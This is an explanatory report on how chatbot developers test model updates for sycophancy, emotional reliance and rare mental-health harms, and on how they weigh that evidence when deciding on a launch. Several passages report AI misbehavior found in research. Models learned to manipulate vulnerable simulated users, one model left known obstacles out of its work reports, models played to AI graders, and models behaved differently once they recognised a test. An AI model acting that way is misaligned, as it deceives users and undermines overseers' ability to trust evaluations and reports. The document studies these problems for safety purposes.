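In the randomized part of the trial, people with the engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. Yet at the same amount of daily use, people with the engaging voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. That comparison leaves out any harm from spending more time, and the benefit faded among heavy users. Even so, the result is evidence against treating every increase in engagement as a warning sign. A company needs a second measure to tell whether more engagement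 is helping or harming users.

A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automated analysis on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. An average over all users will mostly reflect people who ask about things like recipes and spreadsheets, and the users most likely to come to harm will barely affect it.

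### Harms too rare for the test

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Among 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people, though the estimate doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused these signs.

Suppose a company tests a candidate on 10,000 people, keeps another 10,000 on the current model, and the candidate doubles the rate. The company should expect about 7 cases with the current model and 14 with the candidate. For counts this small, z is roughly the difference divided by the square root of the total, or 7/√21 ≈ 1.5. That is below 1.96, so the analyst would report no significant difference. Actual counts will vary by chance, but a test of this size would detect a real doubling only about one time in three. The 52% win rate from the earlier example, also over 10,000 comparisons, has a z of 4.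 The company would see a clear win for the candidate and a psychosis result that looks like noise.

Analysts can work out in advance how many people they need. A common standard is 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real effect of the given size four times out of five. For a rare event, the number needed in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (old rate + new rate) ÷ (new rate − old rate)²

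The 1.96 is the threshold for a significant result, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% requirement. With rates of 0.0007 and 0.0014, the formula gives about 34,000 people per group. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so smaller effects need far larger tests. The table also includes a case where the tool that looks for symptoms wrongly flags one healthy user in 1,000. Those false alarms appear in both groups and make the real difference harder to detect.

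| What the company wants to detect | Needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| A win rate of 52% instead of 50% | 4,900 comparisons |
| A doubling of signs of psychosis or mania, from 0.07% to 0.14% | 34,000 users per group |
| The same doubling, with a tool that wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy users | 66,000 users per group |
| A rise of one fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084% | 616,000 users per group |

If a change that raised the rate by a fifth reached all 800 million weekly users, about 112,000 more people would show these signs each week. A small company may be unable to detect such a change before launch, but OpenAI could do it with about 0.15% of its weekly users. At that scale, the main obstacle is that win rates and return rates don't count people in crisis, so nobody will find the extra cases unless the company looks for them.

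The usual metrics may even count those people as successes. Sharma, McCain and colleagues describe users who consulted Claude compulsively, over 40 to 300 or more exchanges, and kept coming back despite saying they meant to manage without it. These users would raise the return rate.

Training on user feedback could make this worse. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. If such a model raised its approval among the vulnerable 2% from 60% to 95% and left the others unchanged, its overall approval would rise by 0.7 percentage points, which would look like a modest success in a large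 A/B test. The later Claude ratings show that real users, too, can reward answers that mislead them, but not that Claude or any other commercial chatbot has learned to pick out vulnerable people.

Some harms also develop too slowly for a short test to detect. In most of the Claude conversations that could distort someone's view of reality, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Comparing two answers side by side covers only one step in that process, and the user may like each step.

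A company could address part of this by running a harm classifier on the conversations in both groups and comparing the results, as it would compare return rates. Sharma, McCain and colleagues have shown that classifying conversations at this scale is feasible, although they warn that their classifiers make mistakes. The harm rate would then be a guardrail metric, a number that must not get worse while the company tries to improve another. It would still measure only the change from the current model, so a candidate that causes as much harm as the current model would pass.

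## What behavior reviews and model-spec tests measure

Behavior reviews and model-spec tests check whether a model's answers are good for users and follow the company's own rules. Someone has to read the answers to judge this, because an A/B win rate shows only which ones users liked. Companies have experienced staff talk to the model, score its replies to prompts that invite flattery, and check its answers against the published spec. These methods can catch faults that users reward, but they miss some.

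### Hands-on expert review

In a vibe check, reviewers type whatever they like, follow up on odd answers, and can continue a conversation to see where it leads. OpenAI says its reviewers ask whether the model's replies feel helpful, respectful and true to the values in the Model Spec. The result is an opinion rather than a score.

Hands-on review can catch a fault that nobody has written a test for, as it did with HH. OpenAI later conceded that the reviewers were "picking up on a blind spot in our other evals and metrics".

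One correct call doesn't show that reviewers are reliable. OpenAI's account omits how many people took part and how often two reviewers agreed. If reviewers seldom agree, an objection may reflect the reviewer more than the model.

The nearest published figure comes from clinicians. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI described how psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 replies to people in serious distress. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck. If each clinician rejected half the replies at random, two of them would still agree half the time. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

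kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With 74% observed agreement and 50% expected by chance, kappa is 0.48, which is usually called moderate. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The raters were trained professionals judging the same replies. Behavior reviewers each hold their own conversations with a model and rely partly on taste, so they may well agree less.

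A company could estimate how much a reviewer's objection should raise its concern about a model. Suppose one candidate model in five is seriously sycophantic, and a reviewer objects to three-quarters of those but also to a quarter of the rest. When that reviewer objects, the chance that the model is seriously sycophantic rises from 20% to 43%. A second, independent objection from an equally reliable reviewer raises it to 69%. If the two reviewers have already discussed the model, the second objection raises it less, because one may be repeating the other.

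To replace these invented rates with real ones, reviewers would have to write down each verdict before comparing notes, then check it against what happened. With about five major updates a year, that would take a long time unless reviewers also tested some models that engineers had deliberately made sycophantic.

Reviews can also be larger and blind. In August 2025, ChatGPT users complained that GPT-5 was stiff compared with GPT-4o. Surge AI, a company that supplies human raters, then had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations with the two models without knowing which was which. They spent 750 hours, or about 53 minutes per conversation. A rater who spends that long with a model is much more likely to notice that it agrees with everything than a user who picks between two answers in seconds. But paid evaluators don't know the company's rules as well as its model designers do, and they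 may enjoy flattery as much as users do.

### Automated sycophancy tests

Developers need a separate test for sycophancy because the usual benchmarks barely detect it. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to answer in a warmer tone, then asked them about medicine, general facts and conspiracy theories. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the originals. The warm versions were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these problems.

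In the simplest sycophancy test, the tester asks each question twice, once plainly and once after hinting at what the user believes, and counts how often the model's answer shifts to match the hint. The questions have known answers, so no one has to judge the replies and anyone can reproduce the score. But much of what people complained about in HH was enthusiasm for bad plans, which has no right answer to check against. To score that, a grader has to read the reply and decide whether the praise was deserved.

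OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores for replies to a fixed set of messages that resembled real ChatGPT traffic and could draw out a bad response. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 0.052, and the slower version that reasons before answering 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports the same improvement as a fall in sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%.

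The card's sycophancy section doesn't give the number of prompts. If there were 1,000, the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 would be about seven standard errors, far more than chance would likely produce. The gap between the two GPT-5 versions would be only about 1.3 standard errors, too small to be sure that reasoning helped.

OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of live replies from early A/B tests. The fast GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. After HH, OpenAI had admitted that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show this problem, and this measurement added one. The card gives only the relative drop. A 69% fall would leave about one in 32 replies sycophantic if the original rate was 10%, or one in 320 if it was 1%.

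OpenAI also discloses in the card that it used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. This is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, since Anthropic's experiment with a preference model suggests that general training for good answers may not reduce it. It also makes the test results harder to interpret, because the model was trained on a measure similar to the one used in the test. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, raised the worry that a model trained this way learns to flatter without people noticing. Mowshowitz still considered subtler flattery a large improvement in the short term. The live-traffic result is evidence against the worst version of this worry only if the grader can detect subtle flattery.

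OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy sometimes lowers user satisfaction, though it said that GPT-5 improved on other measures at the same time. It also wrote that the four optional personalities launched with GPT-5 met its "bar" on internal sycophancy tests, but it did not publish the bar.

Anthropic's sycophancy results varied greatly with the test. Its tool Petri has one AI model play a user over many turns while another scores the conversation. In *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025), Anthropic reported that its three Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. For a harder test, it had the new models continue older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Some of the conversations may have needed no correction,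 because Anthropic hadn't filtered them for bad replies.

Anthropic attributed the low scores to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and found that the pushback could feel excessive to users. Haiku 4.5 did best on the hard test, but it might therefore do worse in an A/B test.

When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said the model was less sycophantic, but the announcement gave no figure for the reduction.

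The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) has no heading for sycophancy. The alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers whether the model respects restrictions, deceives users or oversteps its task, but has no separate sycophancy score. This emphasis fits what the models now do, which includes long tasks on a user's computer.

One of the newer faults resembles sycophancy, though. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for OpenAI's November models, reports that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception". If a model doesn't mention a missing file, for example, the user hears what they would like to hear and will probably rate the report well because they never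 learn about the file.

### Emotional reliance and long conversations

A chatbot can encourage people to depend on it without flattering them or getting a fact wrong, so OpenAI tests for emotional reliance separately. When it launched GPT-5, it said the problem was hard to measure, partly because it seemed rare. Two months later it had a test, which *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) used to compare the default ChatGPT model of August 15 with an October 3 update that OpenAI had worked on with more than 170 mental health experts. AI graders checked whether each reply broke the company's policies.

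*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* reports that, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the August model followed OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance 50% of the time and the October model 97%. The August model came out about a week after GPT-5's launch, when OpenAI was reporting much lower sycophancy. Low sycophancy was evidently a poor predictor of how well a model followed the rules on emotional reliance.

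OpenAI's hard test sets can exaggerate the difference between an old model and a new one, because OpenAI builds them around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two equally good models each fail a random 10% of prompts. On the prompts that the first model failed, the second will pass about 90% and look far better. OpenAI warns that error rates on these sets don't represent ordinary use. It separately estimated that the October update cut unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80%.

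Many tests grade only the last reply in a prepared conversation. The model didn't write the earlier replies, so the test can't show whether it would have led the user there. This gap is serious because most of the reality-distorting conversations that Anthropic's researchers found got worse as they went on. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in long, deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users who responded to whatever it wrote. Graders checked every reply, and the score was the share that followed policy. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and on a separate emotional-reliance test that applied the stricter rules for users under 18.

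A per-reply safety score can make whole conversations look safer than they are. If 98% of replies are safe and failures occur at random, a 20-reply conversation has only a 67% chance of having no failures. Real failures probably cluster in a few conversations, so the true share without failures could be higher, but someone in a crisis is likely to be in one of the conversations with failures.

Simulated users are also programs, and may not get attached or worn down as a lonely person does. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI instead took real ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use, removed the model's last reply, had the new model write a replacement, and labeled the results automatically. The method predicted that the share of replies breaking the mental health policy would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5 by comparing its forecasts with how that model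 had behaved in use. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rare behaviors.

This method samples ordinary traffic, so it avoids the problem of handpicked failures. It could measure sycophancy before any user talks to the model, if OpenAI added a label for it. But it replaces only the final reply in each conversation, so it would miss a model that slowly draws someone into depending on it, because another model wrote the earlier replies.

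### Spec conformance tests

In a conformance test, testers take a rule from the spec, write prompts on which a model might break it, and have a grader compare each answer with the rule's text. The rules on sycophancy are short. OpenAI's Model Spec says the assistant exists to help the user, "not flatter them or agree with them ...". Claude's constitution says Claude "should not be sycophantic" and forbids it to optimize for engagement or reliance. A grader can easily apply either rule to a model that calls a soggy cereal cafe a brilliant idea, but the rules don't settle how much encouragement a nervous first-time novelist should get.

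A total score can hide a failure on any one rule. Guo and Wolfe's 596 conversations had to cover the whole Model Spec. If six of them concerned sycophancy, a model that failed all six would lose about one percentage point, less than a company might gain by improving the model's formatting. For a launch decision, the scores on individual rules matter more than the total, but each is based on very few prompts.

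The SpecEval audit uses a developer's own models to judge whether its models follow its rules, and found compliance gaps of up to 20% between companies. When these judges find violations, the company can hardly blame a biased judge. A high score is weaker evidence, because the judge may share the model's mistakes. For example, a judge that treats lavish praise as good manners will pass a model trained to treat it the same way.

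Models sometimes break a spec because the spec itself is flawed. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used AI to write scenarios in which a model could not fully satisfy two reasonable values at once, then tested 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on them. The models gave sharply different answers in more than 70,000 cases. Where OpenAI's models disagreed most among themselves, they were 5 to 13 times as likely to all break the company's spec. The researchers traced many of these cases to rules that contradicted each other or could be read in more than one way.

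Sycophancy often involves a conflict between kindness and honesty. When a grieving user shows the chatbot a eulogy with a factual error in it, for example, two different answers could both follow the spec on a fair reading. Zhang and colleagues had three leading AI models judge whether answers complied with the spec, and the judges agreed moderately (kappa 0.42), about as much as the clinicians appear to. A slight drop in the conformance score between versions may therefore come from a judge's reading of an unclear rule.

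### When an AI grades the answers

Nearly all of these tests use AI graders, because no company could pay people to read so many replies. These graders have biases, and a company can correct the ones it has found. On HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI runs on its models, longer answers tend to score higher because they have more chances to include something that earns points. OpenAI therefore subtracts points for length, which lowered GPT-5.5's score on the clinician version from 57.2 to 51.8.

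Flattery is a harder bias to correct. A grader trained on people's choices may favor flattery, a bias Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in preference models. A capable model may also learn what graders reward. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz thought GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one critic's impression, mostly of work tasks.

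The usual check on an AI grader is to have people grade a sample too. OpenAI did this for the test of factual errors in its GPT-5 card and found that humans and the AI grader agreed on 75% of claims. When researchers examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. They could tell who was right because factual claims can be looked up. OpenAI reports no such comparison in the card's sycophancy section, and a disagreement about whether praise was excessive would be harder to settle.

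### Models that recognize a test

Relying on these scores means assuming that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does with users. Newer models often notice when they are being tested. Many of them write out their reasoning before answering, and testers search it for remarks that the situation looks like an evaluation. In August 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found such awareness of an alignment test in 14% of GPT-5's samples. A year later, Apollo reported rates in the GPT-6 Astra card of 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and 50.6% for Astra at its highest setting. The 2025 and 2026 tests may not have used the same scenarios, so comparing Astra with GPT-5.5 is safer than comparing either with GPT-5. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed even more signs of awareness, as Mowshowitz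 noted from its system card.

Awareness of being tested matters only if it changes behavior, and the evidence on that is mixed. In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single environment, and peralice called the work very tentative.

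Apollo Research found no consistent link in GPT-5 between awareness of being tested and deception within any one scenario. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious violations than Sol. Apollo also tested Astra, but did not consider the low rates of misbehavior it found substantial evidence either way, because Astra showed awareness of being tested and the testing lasted only three days.

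These experiments tested cheating, sabotage and overstepping instructions, so they don't show how much test awareness distorts a sycophancy score. Ordinary-looking chats may be harder to recognize as tests than a coding task with a planted shortcut. But prompts written to tempt a model into flattery can look contrived, and if the model doesn't write out its reasoning, reviewers can't search it for signs that the model suspected a test. Human reviewers can also give away the test, because someone who spends an hour probing for flattery doesn't write like someone asking for a recipe. Of these measurements, the one OpenAI took of GPT-5 during its early A/B tests would be hardest for a model to tell from normal use, because the replies went to real users.

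## Ways of combining conflicting evidence into one decision

Win rates, sycophancy scores and reviewers' objections have no common scale and can conflict, but someone still has to decide whether to launch. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) wrote in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* that the reasoning behind such decisions is seldom transparent and often varies between teams. They worked at Spotify, which has a written decision rule for its own experiments.

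To combine conflicting evidence into one decision, a company can build a rule from four simpler ones: a weighted score, a fixed threshold, a limit on how much worse than the current model a candidate may be, and a named reviewer's judgment. These simpler rules can lead to very different decisions about the same candidate. Suppose users prefer a candidate's answers in 54% of side-by-side comparisons, but it fails 12% of the prompts on a sycophancy test, compared with 5% for the current model, and three of eight behavior reviewers object to releasing it.

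### Four rules, one candidate

A weighted score converts every result into points and adds them up. Suppose the company awards 2 points for each percentage point of win rate above 50%, and deducts half a point for each percentage point that sycophancy failures rise and 1 point for each reviewer who objects. A candidate with a 54% win rate, a 7-point rise in sycophancy failures and three objecting reviewers scores 8 − 3.5 − 3 = 1.5. If the company's rule is to release any model that scores above zero, it releases this candidate.

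Online experimenters call a combined measure like this an overall evaluation criterion. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Tang and Xu strongly recommend having a single one, possibly a weighted combination of several objectives. Microsoft's search engine Bing weighs revenue against measures such as how often users come back, because pursuing revenue alone could lead it to cover the page with ads. With a combined score, a company also has to settle its trade-offs before it sees the results. But the decision depends heavily on the weights. If each percentage point of extra sycophancy subtracted 1 point instead of half a point, the same candidate would score −2.

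The score can also hide objections. Under the original weights, half a percentage point of win rate cancels one reviewer's objection. With a win rate of 57%, the candidate would launch even if all eight reviewers objected, and an executive who saw only the total of 2.5 would not know that they had. Flattery may even raise the score. If it accounts for 3 of the 4 percentage points by which the candidate beat an even split, it added 6 points to the score through the win rate, while the sycophancy test subtracted only 3.5.

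A fixed threshold avoids that trade. For example, the company might block any model that fails more than 10% of the sycophancy prompts, whatever its win rate. *Test Before You Deploy*, a 2026 paper for businesses that build on other companies' models, recommends separate thresholds for each category of risk, so that an overall improvement can't mask a critical failure. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate of this kind on one application. Over four weeks it passed 36 of 38 runs and rejected the first two, in which the software cited its evidence too rarely. The pass rate doesn't show whether the gate was working well or was too lenient.

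Thresholds are unreliable for models close to the limit. On a test of 200 prompts, a model whose true failure rate is exactly 10% would show a failure rate of 12% or higher about one time in five. A threshold also doesn't measure change from the old model, so a rise from 5% to 9% would pass a 10% limit.

The third approach compares the candidate with the current model and allows it to be worse by no more than a set margin, say 2 percentage points. The candidate is worse by 7, so the company holds it. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and it requires evidence that the candidate is within the margin. In the earlier psychosis example, cases doubled from 7 to 14, but the increase was not statistically significant, so a rule that blocks only statistically significant harm would let the candidate through. A rule that required proof of no more than a 50% increase would stop it, because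 the data are consistent with a doubling. That rule would also stop a harmless candidate until the company ran a larger test.

The last option is to have a named person hear all the evidence and decide. How much three objections out of eight should count depends on how often these reviewers object. Suppose again that one candidate in five is seriously sycophantic, and that the reviewers form their views separately. If each reviewer objects to three-quarters of the sycophantic candidates and a quarter of the others, the chance of serious sycophancy after three objections and five approvals is only 3%, because two objections would be normal for a good model. If they object less often, to half of the sycophantic candidates and 5% of the others, the chance after the same vote is 91%. Someone who knows the reviewers can judge which case is closer, and can also read what they wrote. The rise in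 test failures should increase either estimate.

The table applies the rules to the invented candidate and to two variants with different sycophancy scores. It assumes a test large enough that chance doesn't affect the results.

| Rule | Failures rise from 5% to 12% | From 5% to 9% | From 11% to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score above zero | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| Block above 10% failures | Hold | Launch | Hold |
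| No more than 2 points worse | Hold | Hold | Launch |
| Named reviewer decides | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer |

The weakness of the last row is that nobody can predict the verdict or check it against a standard. Kohavi, Tang and Xu put personal opinion, including expert opinion, at the bottom of their hierarchy of evidence and randomized experiments near the top. Microsoft's experience gives this ranking some support, since only a third of the ideas it tested improved the metrics they were meant to improve. But the hierarchy ranks evidence about cause and effect. An A/B test is the best way to learn whether a new model raised the return rate, while a reviewer who has read the conversations may know more about whether the increase is good for users.

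### How standards drift

The margin rule stops the hypothetical candidate, but it would let the same fault build up over several updates. With a limit of 2 percentage points per update, the failure rate can rise from 5% to 15% in five updates, or about a year at the pace OpenAI kept with GPT-4o. By the fourth update, at 13%, the model in use would be worse than the candidate the company had refused. The weighted score has the same weakness, because it deducts points only for the latest change.

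Drug regulators use the term bio-creep for small, individually acceptable losses that add up over successive approvals. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates this for diagnostic software. A new version could be up to 5 points worse on each of two measures, the share of sick people the software caught and the share of healthy people it cleared. Each version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two, so both measures fell by 1.25 points every two updates. A policy that compared each version only with the last approved one kept approving them, and the software ended up significantly worse than the original on both measures.

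Comparing every version with the original, instead of with the last version, doesn't prevent quality from drifting down. Once the software has improved a good deal, a later version can lose most of the gains and still pass. In a simulation where quality rose and fell, this policy did worst of those that tested updates. The policies that controlled the drift required a new version to be acceptable against every version approved before it, which in effect means staying within the allowed margin of the best one so far. However, checking only the last version gave better average performance in the same simulation, because it approved good updates more easily.

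Whether GPT-5.1 Instant, a ChatGPT model, was an improvement depended on which earlier version OpenAI compared it with. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), it beat the August version of GPT-5 Instant on every test in a set of difficult conversations, but did slightly worse than the October version on four of them, including mental health and emotional reliance. Early A/B data also suggested worse results on emotional reliance than in October, with low statistical confidence.

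Running a fixed set of old test prompts on every update makes slow changes easier to see. *RADE* (2026) adds a statistic: the share of requests on which two consecutive versions take a different kind of action, such as answering or refusing. According to the paper, this statistic misses changes in what an answer contains. A frank reply and a flattering one both count as answering, so a drift toward sycophancy would not raise it. Staff also can't easily predict which answers to recheck. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined updates that raised average accuracy but made some individual answers worse, and found no single signal that identified those answers across tasks.

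Drift also weakens the rollback, the usual remedy for a bad launch, because the restored version may have drifted too. OpenAI rolled back to GG, which was already flattering. A company that wants a sound fallback has to test the old version against a fixed standard too, before it needs to restore it.

### Guardrail metrics

Companies that run thousands of experiments a year faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. In the 2012 paper *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues described a bug at Bing that gave users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more ads. Executives watched both numbers closely, and on either one the broken version looked like a success. The researchers concluded that a company should aim for something closer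 to satisfaction, such as how often people return, and should not pursue revenue without constraints. Return rate was the better choice for a search engine, where users who get bad results can go elsewhere, but it is less safe for a chatbot that people may return to because it flatters them.

A guardrail metric is one of those constraints. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) gives page load time at Microsoft as an example. Almost any new feature slows a page slightly, so Microsoft tolerated small slowdowns but generally not large ones.

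Spotify's rule combines success metrics and guardrails. Staff should ship a change only if:

- at least one success metric is significantly better;
- every guardrail passes a non-inferiority test;
- no metric is significantly worse; and
- the checks on the experiment itself turn up no fault.

If sycophancy is a guardrail, the result under this rule is to hold the hypothetical candidate, even if its win rate were higher. Spotify treats the result as a recommendation, so a person still decides.

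More guardrails mean more false alarms. Schultzberg and colleagues calculated that if ten guardrails are independent and each test has an 80% chance of clearing a harmless change, all ten will clear it only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The remedy is to run larger tests, so that each guardrail clears a harmless change about 98% of the time. Larger tests are a real burden for a chatbot company that wants to add blocking tests for sycophancy, emotional reliance and several kinds of manipulation, but without them staff will soon learn to dismiss the alarms.

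When an experiment breaches a guardrail, Airbnb refers it to the teams affected, according to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021). The system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and Airbnb stopped about five of them. A chatbot company could similarly refer a breach to someone with a veto. A company can also fix a change that breaches a guardrail. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* describes a change to Bing's ads that raised revenue but hurt user engagement. Engineers cut the number of ads per search until the effect on users was neutral, and the change still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year.

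Guardrails don't necessarily protect users, though. The later Kohavi book divides them into those that check the experiment and those that protect the business. Airbnb's strictest guardrail, which escalates any statistically significant loss, however small, is meant for especially sensitive metrics. InfoQ gives revenue as an example.

### Engagement as a guardrail at Facebook

Facebook is the best-documented case of a company whose engagement and safety evidence conflicted. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), part of a Wall Street Journal series based on internal documents, describes how the company changed its News Feed ranking in 2018 to favor what it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI.

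MSI was a weighted score in which a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30, with multipliers for who was interacting with whom. An angry comment therefore counted as much as a kind one. In tests that August, the change mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But in repeated company surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Facebook's data scientists later concluded that the heavy weight on reshared posts was amplifying angry voices, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

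Facebook's team responsible for trustworthy content proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of people were likely to reshare. In early tests on civic and health posts, this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted it for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked chief executive Mark Zuckerberg to extend it. In an April memo, she reported that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

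Engagement was the guardrail at Facebook, so the safety fix had to leave the engagement score nearly unchanged. The fix could fail even if it was as good for users as the team believed, because the posts it was meant to suppress raised that score. Engagement gave Facebook a reason to refuse a fix, whereas OpenAI used it as a reason to overrule an objection when it launched HH. A company that makes sycophancy a guardrail for new models may still require its sycophancy fixes to hold the return rate steady, and the second requirement can undo much of the first.

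The case has limits as a precedent. The memo is Stepanov's summary of one meeting, taken from a collection of leaked documents. Facebook also did not always put engagement first. Zuckerberg had said in 2018 that he expected the original change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook, and it did. In August 2021 Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares of political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that any ranking system risks promoting some harmful content. But the meeting was not an isolated episode. Fortune (2021), drawing on thousands of pages that a former employee gave to Congress, reported numerous cases in which staff found serious problems and the company overlooked or ignored them, and it held Zuckerberg ultimately responsible.

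### When an objection should stop a launch

None of these rules says how sure a company must be that an objection is right before acting on it. A short calculation does. Let p be the chance that the objection is right, H the harm of a bad launch and D the cost of a needless delay. If the company launches, its expected loss is p × H. If it holds a model that turns out to be fine, it loses D, so its expected loss from holding is (1 − p) × D. Holding is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to:

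p > D ÷ (H + D)

If a bad launch would do nine times as much harm as a needless delay, the company should hold whenever the chance that the reviewers are right is above 10%, even if it thinks they are probably wrong. The hypothetical vote of three out of eight would justify a hold if it meant a 91% chance of serious sycophancy, but not on its own if it meant a 3% chance.

When OpenAI weighed its testers' objections to HH, it held subjective evidence to a higher standard. Comparing expected harms doesn't require one, because a vague objection lowers the probability that the testers are right, but not to zero. Even if OpenAI had put that probability at one in five, it should have held HH back if launching a bad model would do more than four times as much harm as delaying a good one. Users would have kept the existing model during a delay.

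Users bear part of D, because they wait longer for better answers in math or medicine and keep using an old model with its faults. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, accepts that stricter checks delay useful updates, and suggests stricter release processes for powerful tools and looser ones for assistants that can only read information. This would set the threshold by H. But HH could cause harm through words alone, so a company that treats every chatbot that only talks as low risk will set H too low.

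The easier a launch is to reverse, the smaller H becomes. Suppose a company releases an update to 5% of users first and would withdraw it if something went wrong. Harm falls to about a twentieth, from 9D to 0.45D, and the break-even chance rises from 10% to 69%. Most objections would then be a reason to release slowly and monitor the results. However, 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users in spring 2025 was still 25 million people.

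The saving also depends on noticing the fault in time. If staff have an even chance of spotting it during the first stage, the expected harm is about 4.7D and the break-even chance is 17%. Airbnb watches experiments in near real time for their first 24 hours, which Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues considered long enough to catch major problems (*How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*). A broken payment page shows up within a day, but flattery may raise every metric being monitored. HH was so extreme that users mocked it within hours, while GG had been flattering people for weeks without being rolled back.

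Rolling back a model doesn't undo the harm it has already done to users. Some may have stopped taking medication or sent a furious message with the chatbot's encouragement, and those who came to believe in a conspiracy may go on believing it. These harms are more likely when people bring personal problems to a chatbot, and OpenAI admitted after HH that this had become much more common than a year earlier. A careful estimate of H therefore includes both harm that a quick rollback would reduce and harm that it would not.

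The answer also depends on whose losses the decision-maker counts. Users suffer most of H, while much of D falls on the company, in lost growth and idle engineers. If the company bears only a tenth of the harm, through bad press or lawsuits, it will treat an H of 9D as 0.9D. Its break-even chance is then 53% instead of 10%, and it will launch despite any objection it thinks is probably wrong.

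## Who has the written power to stop a launch

The executive who decides on a launch bears only part of the harm if it goes badly, so it matters who else has a say. The leading developers publish rules on who can stop a launch, but they wrote them mainly for models that could help someone make a weapon or attack computer networks. An update that makes a chatbot more flattering usually falls outside these rules.

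### Four powers over a launch

People involved in a launch may have the power to recommend, approve, veto or reverse it. If someone who can only recommend stays silent, or someone with a veto does, the launch goes ahead. If someone whose approval is required stays silent, the launch waits. Once a model is released, it stays live until someone with the power to reverse the launch acts.

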